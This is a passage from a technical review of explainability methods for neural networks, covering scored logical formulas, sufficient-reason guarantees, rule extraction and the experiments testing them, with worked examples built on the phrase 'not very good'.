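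*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) measures how well a classifier predicts when it is kept readable by limiting the number of patterns and feature pairs it can use. Across 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic, the classifier's average AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, was within 1.4 points of that of large ensembles of boosted trees, which had 14 to 28 times as many components. Its performance fell on datasets that required interactions among more than two features. These results show that short descriptions can predict tabular outcomes well, but a network trained without such a limit may still compute its predictions in a way that has no short description.

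### Searching without trying every formula

When there are too many formulas to check, people often discard features that look unimportant on their own. Krishnamoorthy warns that this removes features that have an effect only in combination with others. In the table of correlations above, "good" has a correlation of exactly zero, so this method would discard it first, even though it appears in the chosen formula.

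Beam search is a less drastic method that keeps a few of the best short formulas, extends each by one feature in every permitted way, keeps the best of the results and repeats. Researchers use it to describe what a neuron in an image network responds to, with formulas such as ("cat" OR "car") AND "white". They choose the formula whose image regions overlap most, as measured by IoU, with the regions where the neuron is active. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) speeds up the search with estimates that are guaranteed not to discard the best formula inside the beam, though the search can still miss a better formula outside it.

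*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first practical algorithm that finds the best formula within fixed limits. The algorithm builds formulas one concept at a time, usually up to three, using OR, AND and AND NOT. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It drops a partial formula and all its extensions if their highest possible IoU is below a value that another partial formula is sure to reach.

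With 1,198 concepts, the exact search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take 400 million hours. In this setting, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The best formulas fit only slightly better than the ones beam search found. In the first network, they raised the average IoU for the affected neurons from 0.073 to 0.077.

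The two searches could return formulas that differed more in wording than in score. For one neuron, beam search returned ("ball pit" OR "flower") AND NOT "dining room", while the exact search returned ("flower" AND NOT "dining room") OR "ball pit". Both have the same IoU because they differ only on images of a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset has none. The beam-search formula suggests that the neuron would not respond to such an image, which the data cannot confirm.

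Explanations of single predictions could use the same kind of pruning, with a bound from the sorting argument. Adding an AND to a formula can only shrink the set of subsets for which it is true, so no extension can do better than the best cut-off among the terms the formula includes. For "very", those terms are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the best cut-off gives a correlation of 0.15. Since "not" alone reaches 0.67, a search can skip every formula that begins with "very AND".

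## How do scored formulas differ from rules that guarantee a prediction?

A relevance score measures how much a relation between features contributes to a prediction. It does not guarantee that the prediction would stay the same if the rest of the input changed. Researchers in formal explainability look for rules that guarantee this.

Rules that guarantee a prediction are based on sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The complete input is always a sufficient reason, so the interesting ones are minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would break the guarantee. A minimal sufficient reason is also called an abductive explanation or a prime implicant. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) treats all three as the same notion for yes-or-no decisions.

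Suppose the model classifies a text as negative when its score is below zero. "Not very good" scores −2, so it is negative. If we keep "not" and mask the other words in every possible way, the scores are −1 for "not", −1 for "not very", −2 for "not good" and −2 for the full phrase. All four are below zero, so "not" alone is a sufficient reason. It is minimal because the fully masked input scores 0, which isn't negative. It is the only minimal reason because no version of the phrase without "not" scores below zero.

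### Dropping features one at a time

The usual search starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one by one. It checks each time whether the prediction can now change, and if so, fixes that feature again.

- Free "not": "very good" scores 4, so the prediction can change and "not" stays fixed.
- Free "very": "not good" and "not very good" both score −2, so "very" stays free.
- Free "good" as well: all four versions that contain "not" score below zero, so "good" stays free too.

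One pass over the features is enough, because freeing more of them can only give the prediction more ways to change. A feature that the search had to keep earlier is therefore still necessary at the end.

A minimal reason is not always the smallest one (*Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, 2026). Suppose a bank's model approves applicants with a steady income who also have either no debts or both a guarantor and savings. An applicant who meets all four conditions has two minimal reasons: income and no debts, or income, guarantor and savings. A search that drops "no debts" first ends with the three-feature reason, while one that drops "guarantor" first ends with the two-feature reason. According to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), the number of checks needed to find a minimal reason grows in proportion to the number of features, but finding the smallest can take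 exponentially many.

### Why "not" is enough although "not" AND "good" scores −5

The sufficient reason for "not very good" leaves out "good", yet the formula "not" AND "good" has a score of −5. Both results are correct because the sufficient reason guarantees only that the model's score is below zero, while the −5 measures how much adding "not" changes the effect of "good" when "very" is present. "Good" raises the model's score by 4 without "not" and lowers it by 1 with "not".

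The interaction is also why the guarantee holds. When "not" is present, the −4 for the pair outweighs the 3 for "good", so adding "good" can only lower the score. Without the −4, "not good" would score 2 and the guarantee would fail.

Even so, neither result determines the other. The additive model with −3.33 for "not", 0.17 for "very" and 1.17 for "good" has the same sufficient reason, but its score for "not" AND "good" is zero. Conversely, the −5 is calculated from four masked outputs, which don't include the output for "not" alone. If that output were 1 instead of −1, the formula would still score −5, but "not" would no longer guarantee a negative result.

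The guarantee also depends on the threshold. If "negative" meant a score below −1, the minimal sufficient reason would be "not" and "good" together, but the −5 would stay the same.

The two approaches differ more on longer inputs. The table shows four rules over ten features, with every feature present. The model outputs 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise, and the scores use weights of 1.

| Rule | Score of each single feature | Minimal sufficient reasons |
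|---|---|---|
| At least one is present | 0 | 10, with one feature each |
| At least five are present | 0 | 252, with five features each |
| All ten are present | 1 | 1, with all ten features |
| An odd number are present | −1 | 1, with all ten features |

The first row is the rule from the review with ten complaints. Every feature scores zero, even though each one alone guarantees the prediction. Someone who discarded the features that score zero would discard all ten reasons. The second row shows the opposite problem, because 252 correct reasons are too many to read and showing just one would hide how many alternatives there are.

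Formal feature attribution combines the two approaches by giving features importance scores, such as the share of minimal reasons that contain each feature. By that measure, the loan applicant's income would score 1 and each of the other three conditions would score 1/2. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes formal feature attribution as an extension of abductive explanations.

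### Which values the free features can take

Masking either keeps or removes each free word. Formal methods usually let a free feature take any value in its range, which for text could mean any other word. Such a replacement could produce "not very bad", which is mild praise, so "not" would no longer guarantee a negative result under this stricter test.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason:

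- A baseline reason keeps the prediction when all the free features take one fixed set of values, such as the mask token that some language models see in training.
- A probabilistic reason keeps the prediction with at least a chosen probability when the free values come from a given distribution.
- A robust reason keeps the prediction for every combination of values in a chosen domain.

Testing "not" under every masking of the other words is a robust test in which each word has two possible values, present or masked. A baseline test runs the model only once, with all the other features masked, so it can miss many combinations that change the prediction. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of three features are present, and all three are. Keeping only the first feature also gives 1, so that feature is a baseline reason. Restoring the second feature changes the output to 0, so the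 first is not a robust reason.

Some methods use a smaller domain. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), the free words vary only within a bounded region around their embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. This excludes most replacements but may still allow words with the opposite meaning, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors.

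The size of the domain affects the length of the explanation. According to *VeriX* (2022), the explanation is empty if no change within the allowed range affects the prediction, and it is the entire input if changing any feature can affect the prediction.

Bassan and colleagues warn that substituting other values can create unrealistic inputs, as masking can. A guarantee over all values covers many word sequences that nobody would write, so the explanation may include some words only to rule out such sequences.

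### How a solver checks a guarantee

A 20-word sentence with one fixed word has 524,288 maskings, and features with continuous values have infinitely many combinations. A solver can check a guarantee without going through them one by one. The analyst gives it a description of how the model computes its output, the values of the fixed features, and the claim that the prediction is different. The solver then searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies all three. If it proves that no such input exists, the fixed features guarantee the prediction.

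For "not very good", the statements "'not' is present" and "the score is at least zero" contradict the model's description, so no counterexample exists. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that finding a minimal sufficient reason is equivalent to finding a minimal set of feature statements that keeps the contradiction. Logicians call this a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and general-purpose tools can already find one.

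For neural networks, even a single check can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest reason is harder. Bassan and colleagues study networks of ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron, and prove that finding the smallest baseline reason is NP-complete. Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems would not always be enough to find the smallest robust reason, or even one guaranteed to be within a factor of slightly less than √n of the minimum length, where n is the number of features.

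Bassan and colleagues train networks to output a set of features along with each prediction. During training, the network runs a second time with only the selected features fixed, and is penalised if the prediction changes or the set is large. They report that the sets are concise and usually preserve the prediction, and that the method needs much less computation than searching for sets after training, with similar accuracy. However, training only encourages the selected features to be sufficient for the prediction and doesn't guarantee it, so a user who needs certainty still has to verify each set.

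### ExplAIner: asking for different guarantees

Users may want the smallest reason, a second reason that differs from the first, or a list of the features that every reason includes. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which users can write such requests as queries without designing a new algorithm for each. These queries are questions about a model, unlike those in Symbolic XAI, which are formulas about an input.

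The language works with partial inputs, in which some features have values and others are open. Its main building blocks are AllPos, which is true if every way of filling in the open features gives a positive prediction, and AllNeg, which is the equivalent for negative predictions. In the worked example, AllNeg is true when "not" is present and the other two words are open. Two more relations compare partial inputs. One tests whether filling in open features of the first can give the second, and the other tests which has more features with values.

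With these pieces, a user can ask whether a feature belongs to every sufficient reason, as income does for the loan applicant, or to at least one minimal reason. The user can also ask for the fewest changes that would reverse a prediction, the most changes that would leave it the same, or a single reason that works for two inputs.

The relation that counts features is needed to identify smallest reasons. FOIL, an earlier language, lacks it, and Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL formula can identify smallest reasons, even for decision trees. Their proof uses a model that outputs yes when all the features in either of two groups are present. Each group is a minimal reason, but only the smaller group is a smallest one. A FOIL formula of fixed complexity cannot distinguish two large groups whose sizes differ by one.

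Any fixed ExplAIner query needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Finding an explanation takes more calls than checking one. Arenas and colleagues define a restricted version of the language for finding explanations. Its algorithm finds one explanation, then repeatedly uses the solver to look for a better one until there is none. They prove that the number of calls grows only polynomially with the number of features.

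These results require that AllPos and AllNeg be quick to compute. Both are quick to compute for decision trees and certain kinds of logic circuit, but not for neural networks in general. The work is theoretical, so it does not show how fast the queries would run on models people actually use.

### How interactions make guarantees expensive

Unlike most neural networks, neural additive models let an analyst work out the worst effect of each feature separately, because they apply a separate small network to each feature and add up the results. The search for a smallest reason then frees the features with the smallest harmful effects first and stops before their total could change the prediction. In the additive model of "not very good", masking "very" or "good" only makes the score more negative, while masking "not" raises it by 3.33, from −2 to above zero, so the search keeps "not" and frees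 the other two words.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, add components that take several features at once. They prove that finding a smallest reason then becomes as hard as for general neural networks, even if each component takes at most a fixed number of features. This is hard because a free feature must have the same value in every component that uses it, so the components' worst cases may be incompatible.

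One solution is to add up the worst cases anyway, a stricter test that Refaeli and colleagues call strong sufficiency. In the worked example, we can treat each nonzero interaction term as a component. With only "not" fixed, the worst cases are −1 for "not", 3 for "good", 1 for "very good" and 0 for both negative terms that involve "good". The total is 3, so "not" fails, because the test counts "good" as present in some terms and absent in others. With "not" and "good" fixed, the worst total is −1 + 3 − 4 + 1 = −1, which passes. This guarantee is valid but fixes one more word than necessary.

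The other solution keeps the ordinary definition but requires a sparse model. Refaeli and colleagues put two features in the same group if they share a component or if a chain of shared components connects them. Different groups have no features in common, so their worst cases are always compatible. If the largest group stays small, the number of verification rounds grows only linearly with the size of the model.

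The amount of computation therefore depends on both how many features each interaction has and how the interactions connect the features. Ten features in five separate pairs form five groups of two. If each feature interacts with the next in a chain, the interactions are still pairs, but all ten features form a single group. The three words of "not very good" also form one group.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both solutions on nine tabular datasets. On all nine, the method for sparse models found shorter explanations on average than dropping features one at a time. On HELOC, a credit dataset, it kept 21% of the features and took about 12 minutes per explanation. Dropping features one at a time kept 55% or 62%, depending on the order, and took 50 minutes or more. The sparse method was slower than dropping features one at a time on a housing dataset and, for one of the two orders, on a diabetes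 dataset. Strong sufficiency gave the shortest average explanation on only four datasets.

In these main tests, the free features could vary only within a radius of 0.1 around their actual values. On the breast cancer data, the sparse method kept 1.6% of the features on average, which is less than one feature per case. Many of those explanations must therefore be empty, like the first extreme in *VeriX*. They show that the prediction is stable under small changes, but a doctor cannot learn from them which measurements the prediction depends on.

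### Rules extracted from networks or built into them

Researchers tried to describe neural networks with rules before either approach existed. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. Neural networks had no such record, so from the 1990s researchers tried to translate trained networks into logic. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) recount this history in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025.

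Rule extraction leaves the network unchanged and usually fits IF-THEN rules or a decision tree to its answers. The rules are guaranteed to describe this fitted copy, but the network may behave differently. Stan and colleagues cite a 2001 argument that extracted rules may leave some of the network's behaviour unexplained, but each rule should be true of it.

In practice, short rule sets miss unusual cases and long ones become unreadable. Stan and colleagues report that compact rules often match networks closely on tabular data. For images, either the number of rules grows or the rules cover only a small part of the network's behaviour.

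Even an exact rule can contain unnecessary conditions. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the path an input takes through a decision tree can include arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions. For example, a tree classifying "not very good" could first test for "good" and then for "not". The path gives the rule "if 'good' and 'not' are present, the review is negative", although "not" alone is enough.

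Other researchers build the rules into the model. In 2023, Ciravegna and colleagues described logic explained networks, whose inputs are concepts that people can name, such as "has wings". Training encourages each network to use only a few of these concepts, so that a short logical formula can summarise when the network predicts each class. Stan and colleagues classify these networks as hybrids, which combine neural and symbolic computation.

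Hybrids now attract more research than extraction. The review counts 46 studies of hybrids from 2020 to 2022 and 69 from 2023 to June 2025, while studies of extraction fell from 37 to 35. On some real-world tasks, hybrids are a few percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. Using a hybrid also requires training a new model, so hybrids can't explain a model that is already in use.

### Comparing the approaches

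The table compares these approaches with scored formulas and with the lists of AND and OR terms that reproduce a network's masked outputs. Here n is the number of features in the input and m is the number in the formula.

| Approach | What it needs | Fidelity | Cost | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored formulas | Outputs on masked inputs | Exact scores, but a formula may cover little of the prediction | At most 2^m model runs with weights of 1 | The analyst decides |
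| AND and OR terms | Outputs on masked inputs | Close match on masked inputs | 2^n model runs | Often dozens of terms for ten features |
| Robust sufficient reasons | A model that a solver can analyse | Certain within the chosen domain | One check per feature, each possibly slow; more for the smallest reason | Anything from no features to all of them |
| Extracted rules | The network's answers on many inputs | Approximate | Fitting a second model | Accurate rule sets can be very long |
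| Built-in rules | A new model | Exact if the rules produce the prediction | Training, and sometimes lower accuracy | Varies with the task |

Refaeli and colleagues criticise popular feature scores because they rely on approximations, sampling or particular ways of changing the input, and so prove nothing about the prediction. Formula scores computed directly from masked outputs are exact and need no approximation or sampling. They still depend on how the input is changed, so the −5 for "not" AND "good", which comes from masking, puts no limit on what the model does with other texts.

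The main objection to rules that guarantee a prediction is that they can take a lot of computation to find and still explain little. It is useful to know that "not" guarantees a negative result, but this does not show that "not" reverses the effect of "good". The rules can also become very long. If every word that a rule leaves free could be replaced by any other word, a negation might appear almost anywhere in a review, and the rule might have to fix most of the review to prevent this.

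An analyst can also test a scored formula as a rule. The formula "good" AND NOT "not" is true for two masked versions of the phrase, which score 3 and 4, so it guarantees a positive result within this set of inputs. For a long review, the analyst could randomly sample 300 maskings on which the formula is true. If the model gives the same prediction for all of them, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rule fails on fewer than 1% of such maskings. This takes only 300 model runs and no solver, but it could miss a rare exception.

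## How well do the scores match model behaviour and human judgement?

A score computed from masked outputs is simple arithmetic on those outputs, so it always agrees with them. Scores from walks, however, may disagree with what the model does when part of the input is missing, and even a correct score may not correspond to anything that people recognise in the input. Schnake and colleagues ran four experiments to test for these problems, besides the one on "A but B" sentences. Two of them use BERT's ratings of film reviews. The others use ViT-Base, an image network with the same kind of layers as BERT, and SchNet, which predicts the energy of molecules.

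### Phrases with and without context

The phrase "very good" is praise by itself, but not in "not very good". Two collections of film reviews differ in whether their human labels take such context into account. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), annotators rated phrases without seeing the rest of the sentence. For Movie Reviews, annotators read each review and highlighted the passages that supported its overall rating.

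Schnake and colleagues scored each phrase S alone, with the formula S AND NOT O, and in context, with the formula S, where O is the rest of the text. The scores for the phrase alone matched the SST labels, and the scores in context matched the Movie Reviews labels. (An appendix to the preprint describes the two the other way round, but the formulas settle the matter, since NOT O is what removes the context.)

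In the worked example, "very good" scores 4 alone. In context it scores −1, because deleting it from the full phrase raises the output from −2 to −1. The Shapley values of the two words add up to 1.33, which matches neither score. A method that gives each word one number can't match both kinds of label when they differ, so the example is a fair demonstration of what formulas add.

How much the SST result shows depends on whether the terms come from masking or from walks. With masking, the score of S AND NOT O is the model's output for the phrase with everything else removed. Agreement with the SST labels then means that BERT rates short texts well, which an analyst could find out without any formulas. Agreement is more interesting with walks because the network processes the complete sentence once, and the walks inside "very good" need not add up to a positive score when "not" is also present.

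The Movie Reviews labels are easy to match for a different reason. Every highlighted passage supports the review's overall rating. An analyst who gave each passage the sign of the model's prediction would therefore be right whenever the model classified the review correctly. Scores in context need to do better than this rule, for example by also distinguishing the highlighted passages from the rest of the review.

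Comparing scores with human labels also tests the model and the explanation together. If BERT had learned to treat a famous director's name as praise, an accurate explanation would give the name a high score that didn't match the annotators' labels. A mismatch can therefore mean that the score is wrong or that the model processes the phrase differently from people.

### Removing and adding words

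The next experiment needs no human labels. Schnake and colleagues used formula scores to order the words in 170 SST samples and 97 Movie Reviews samples. In that order, they removed the words one at a time, or added them one at a time to an empty input, and recorded the model's output after each step. The area under the resulting curve measures how quickly the output changes. They compared their order with a random one and with those from first-order layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and PredDiff, which measures how much the prediction changes on average when plausible values replace a feature.

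DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes such tests as a common way to check whether the highlighted features are necessary for the prediction and whether they are sufficient. Removing words tests necessity and adding them tests sufficiency, and the two tests can give different results. In the review with ten complaints, any one complaint is enough for the negative rating, so no single complaint is necessary.

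The three words in "not very good" can be removed in only six orders, so we can run the whole removal test by hand. The aim is to raise the score from −2 as quickly as possible.

| Order of removal | Output after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | 4, 3, 0 | 2.33 |
| not, good, very | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 |
| very, not, good | −2, 3, 0 | 0.33 |
| good, not, very | −1, 0, 0 | −0.33 |
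| good, very, not | −1, −1, 0 | −0.67 |
| very, good, not | −2, −1, 0 | −1 |

With terms from masking, the absence scores are 4 for NOT "not", −1 for NOT "good" and −2 for NOT "very". These equal the outputs after the first removal in the table, so removing the word with the highest absence score gives the highest possible next point on the curve. If we score the remaining words again and repeat, the outputs are 4, 3 and 0, the best of the six orders. This method optimises what the test measures, one step at a time, so a good result is only weak evidence that the scores explain the model.

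The comparison has another imbalance. Schnake and colleagues rescored the words at every step but kept the LRP and PredDiff rankings from the complete input. In the example, the effect of each word in the full phrase is −6 for "not", −1 for "good" and 0 for "very", so a fixed ranking by deletion effect removes "good" second and averages 1.33. Once "not" is gone, however, "good" has an effect of 4 and "very" has an effect of 1, so an updated ranking removes "very" second and averages 2.33.

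The deletion method then ranks words in exactly the same order as the absence scores for any input, because a word's deletion effect is the current output minus the output without the word, and the current output is the same for every candidate. With masking, any advantage over PredDiff would therefore come from the repeated scoring or from how PredDiff fills the gaps, not from the logic.

The criticism is much weaker if the terms come from walks, because the score of NOT S then comes from a run with every word present. That score could differ a lot from the output after S is removed, so a good curve would be real evidence that the two agree. The preprint does not say which kind of terms the experiment used, and until that is clear, the removal test is weak support for the formulas.

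The samples are big enough to detect only large differences. With 97 reviews, the average difference between two methods must be at least about 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. With 170 samples, it must be at least about 0.15.

A later study by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues avoids the unequal treatment by keeping the ranking fixed for every method in a removal test on their models of cell types. They removed genes starting with the most relevant, then separately starting with the least relevant, and combined the areas under both curves into a score that is higher for better explanations. Cell2Sentence (C2S) is a family of language models that take a cell as a list of gene names, and scGPT is a model trained on gene activity.

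| Method | C2S, 410 million parameters | C2S, 2 billion parameters | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP with AH rules | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

The two versions of LRP differ in how they pass relevance through the layers, and neither is consistently the best. Both did well on all three models, whereas integrated gradients, a popular first-order method, did well on only one. This supports the relevance scores used to build walks. But the test ranks single genes, so LRP could do well on it even if it divided relevance wrongly between single genes and pairs.

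### Predicting results on covered faces

Formulas would be more useful if they could predict how a model behaves on inputs an analyst has not tried. Schnake and colleagues tested this with facial expressions. They explained ViT-Base with formulas about the eyes and the mouth, then used the formulas to predict how well the model would perform on partly covered faces. Their released code uses FER2013, a public dataset of small photographs of faces.

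This problem is a good choice because first-order scores can't solve it. Suppose one network recognises a smile when either the eyes or the mouth are visible, and another only when both are. Each outputs 1 for the complete face. In both networks, the eyes and the mouth each have a Shapley value of 0.5, although covering the mouth doesn't change the first network's output but reduces the second's to 0. The formula "eyes" AND "mouth" distinguishes the networks because its score is −1 for the first and 1 for the second.

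The strength of the evidence again depends on how the terms are computed. With masking, the score of NOT "mouth" is the network's output when the mouth is masked, so computing it already runs most of the experiment that the formula is supposed to predict. It remains uncertain only whether masking has the same effect as the covering used in the test. Walk terms are computed from the uncovered face alone, so a formula built from them predicts the effect of covering the mouth before the network has been run on a face with the mouth hidden.

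Performance also depends on the scores for the incorrect expressions. A happy face might score 5 for "happy" and 1 for "surprised". If covering the mouth changes these scores to 3 and 2, the network is still right, although the "happy" score has fallen by 40%. For another happy face, the scores might change from 5 and 4 to 4.5 and 4.8. The "happy" score has fallen by only 10%, but the network is now wrong. A formula that explains only the "happy" score would rank the first face as more vulnerable. Explaining the difference between two classes' scores avoids this problem, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did for their pairs of cell types.

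Formulas about the eyes and mouth could predict the results well even if the network relies on other regions, which might include the eyebrows or forehead wrinkles. A useful comparison would be to cover other regions of the same size and check whether formulas about them predict the results as well.

### A proton between two oxygen atoms

The chemistry experiment compares scores with a known physical law. Malondialdehyde is a small molecule of nine atoms in which a proton, the nucleus of a hydrogen atom, can move from one oxygen atom to the other. Schnake and colleagues followed this transfer through a simulation and explained SchNet's energy prediction at each stage. The score of "oxygen" AND "hydrogen" tracked the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance r, while the scores of single atoms did not:

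V(r) = 4ε · ((σ/r)^12 − (σ/r)^6)

The constant ε sets the strength of the attraction, and σ is the distance at which the energy is zero. The first part dominates at short distances and pushes the atoms apart, while the second dominates at longer distances and pulls them together.

We can see why the AND should do better if we assume that the energy is a sum of separate contributions from every pair of atoms. Each pair's interaction term then equals its contribution, and all higher-order terms are zero. With weights of 1, the score of "oxygen" AND "hydrogen" is the energy of that pair, so it depends only on the distance between the two atoms. The score of "hydrogen" adds up its contributions with all eight other atoms. Its distances to those atoms change in different ways during the transfer, so even a perfect single-atom score would not follow the curve for one pair.

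SchNet is free to learn more complicated energies, so the result is evidence about what the network learned. For this pair of atoms, its prediction behaves roughly as a chemist would expect, and the formula can isolate that behaviour from the rest of the molecule. Of the four experiments, this one best supports the claim that a relation between features can have a meaning that no single feature has.

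The match with this particular curve is less convincing. The Lennard-Jones potential describes the weak forces between atoms that do not share a bond, whereas the moving hydrogen is always bonded to one of the oxygens, or partly to both. Chemists normally use other curves for bonds. Many curves also look alike over a short range of distances. For example, a straight line fits the Lennard-Jones potential with an R² of 0.96 at five evenly spaced distances from 1.3σ to 1.7σ. A high R² over such a range would show that the score changes steadily with distance, but not that the network has learned the right law.

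The evidence is weaker than it looks for two more reasons. Successive moments in a simulation are very similar, so a thousand of them contain far fewer than a thousand independent observations. The researchers also knew in advance which atoms to put in the formula. Someone studying an unfamiliar reaction would first have to find the right pair, and even a molecule of nine atoms has 36 pairs.

If the terms come from masking, SchNet must also predict energies for incomplete molecules. Malondialdehyde without one of its hydrogens is a different substance, and the distances between its remaining atoms are wrong for that substance. SchNet may therefore be extrapolating far from its training data when it predicts the fragment's energy. Walks do not need the fragment, but they depend on LRP's assumptions about how to divide relevance.

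### Models with known rules

There appears to be no independent test of scored formulas. The closest is the study of cell types, which applied them to larger inputs and a larger language model than the original paper did. However, its first author also co-wrote the original paper.

The same study shows that weak controls can mislead. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated 128 genes that regulate one another through a known network and trained a model to predict what happens when one gene is altered. For each altered gene, they took the six genes that responded most strongly and checked whether LRP scores ranked its direct targets near the top. The scores did much better with the true targets than with randomly chosen targets or shuffled alterations. But they did not match the true network statistically significantly better than they matched rewired networks in which every gene kept its number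 of connections. The scores identified genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish direct targets from the rest.

The experiments with formulas need equally strict controls. For the molecule, one control could be to score other pairs of atoms whose distance changes by a similar amount. If many of those scores also followed a Lennard-Jones curve, the result for oxygen and hydrogen would be much less remarkable.

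Another way to test an explanation is to apply it to a model whose rule is known. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann and Chockler (2025) use a large set of randomly generated logical formulas as models, whereas earlier work used a few written by hand. They calculate the exact importance of each feature and measure how far each tool's answer is from it. Their own tool, B-ReX, performed much better than the others. Their distance measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares probability distributions, so it would need changes to handle scores such as −5 and 4.

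The idea also works for the search that picks the best formula by correlating filter vectors with interaction terms. A problem appears with only two features. The table covers models that output 1 when their rule is true and 0 otherwise, with all four subsets of the two features weighted equally.

| The model's rule | Correlation of the correct rule | Formula that the search picks | Its correlation |
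|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1.00 | A AND B | 1.00 |
| A AND NOT B | 0.82 | A AND NOT B, tied with NOT (A AND B) | 0.82 |
| A OR B | 0.17 | exactly one of A and B | 0.90 |
| exactly one of A and B | 0.82 | NOT (A AND B) | 0.94 |

The search recovers the AND but not the OR. The terms of A OR B are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. The best-matching filter vector leaves out the pair, so the search picks "exactly one of A and B", even though the model also outputs 1 when both features are present. The limits that Schnake and colleagues set for text would exclude this rule because it uses each feature twice. A AND NOT B and B AND NOT A would then tie for the highest score at 0.52, and the correct rule would still score only 0.17.

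Correlating formulas with the masked outputs solves the problem in all four cases, because each model's outputs are identical to the filter vector of the correct rule, so the correlation is 1. The table shows that a high correlation with the terms is not a reliable sign that a formula describes the model's behaviour. It does not show how often the search goes wrong in practice, because real networks are not single logical rules. The R² tests of AND-OR lists and of SPEX don't have this weakness because they compare explanations directly with masked outputs.

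Logical explanations from other methods have had mixed results. *EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compared them with explanations that highlight part of a graph, for networks that classify entries in knowledge graphs (databases of facts about linked entities). The logical methods explained complex, structured data well, but the highlighted subgraphs were more faithful to the network. Similarly, a scored formula can describe what makes a review negative without describing how the model rates reviews.

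The experiments with Symbolic XAI tested too little to justify the word "reliable" in BIFOLD's conclusion that AI systems "often learn reliable rules on their own". The best support comes from the tests with shortened "A but B" sentences and covered faces, where the researchers could compare a formula with the network's performance on changed inputs. But each test used only one network and one kind of input. The networks were also small by the standards of current language models. BERT and ViT-Base have around 100 million parameters each, and a larger model may combine more features at once.

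### What people can do with a formula

The labels in SST and Movie Reviews record what people think about texts, not whether reading a formula helps someone understand the model better. Stan and colleagues report in their review that experiments with human participants are scarce for symbolic explanations in general, and that researchers evaluate their methods in such different ways that results are hard to compare.

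One practical way to test whether someone understands a model is to have them predict its output for a new input. Suppose a person sees an explanation of "not very good" and has to predict the model's score for "very good". Using the Shapley values, they would predict 1.33, but the model's score is 4. Using the four formulas for "not" and "good", they would get the exact score by adding the 4 for "good" AND NOT "not" to the 0 for the case with neither word.

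This is an advantage in theory, but people may not use the scores this way. The model rates "not very good" at −2, which is the sum of all four scores. Someone could easily mistake the −5 score of the formula "not" AND "good" for this rating. To get −2, they have to include the 4 points for "good" AND NOT "not", even though that formula is false for this phrase. An experiment with users could measure how often they make this mistake, and whether a short sentence such as "'good' counts in favour unless 'not' is present" works better than the scores.

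The number of formulas also matters, since it doubles with each word they cover. A person who sees only the top-scoring formula has less to read but can no longer add up the cases. Nobody has established how many scored formulas it is best to show, and the answer probably differs between a casual user and an auditor who can spend hours on one prediction.

Experts' knowledge can partly substitute for user studies. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues collected marker genes from five external resources, checked them against the cells in their dataset without using the models' predictions, and tested whether LRP gave these genes high scores. LRP ranked them far better than a list sorted by gene activity did. When the models had to choose among 22 types of blood cell, the scores also matched the markers more closely for correct predictions than for wrong ones. A poor match could therefore warn a biologist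 to check a prediction again. The test used first-order scores, so it is still unknown whether formulas would give a better warning.

Stan and colleagues recommend user studies, or tests designed around auditors' work, for explanations meant for high-stakes decisions. BIFOLD names medicine and security as fields where Symbolic XAI could be especially useful. A misread score could affect a patient, so researchers need to test whether doctors can predict the model's behaviour from its formulas before anyone relies on them.
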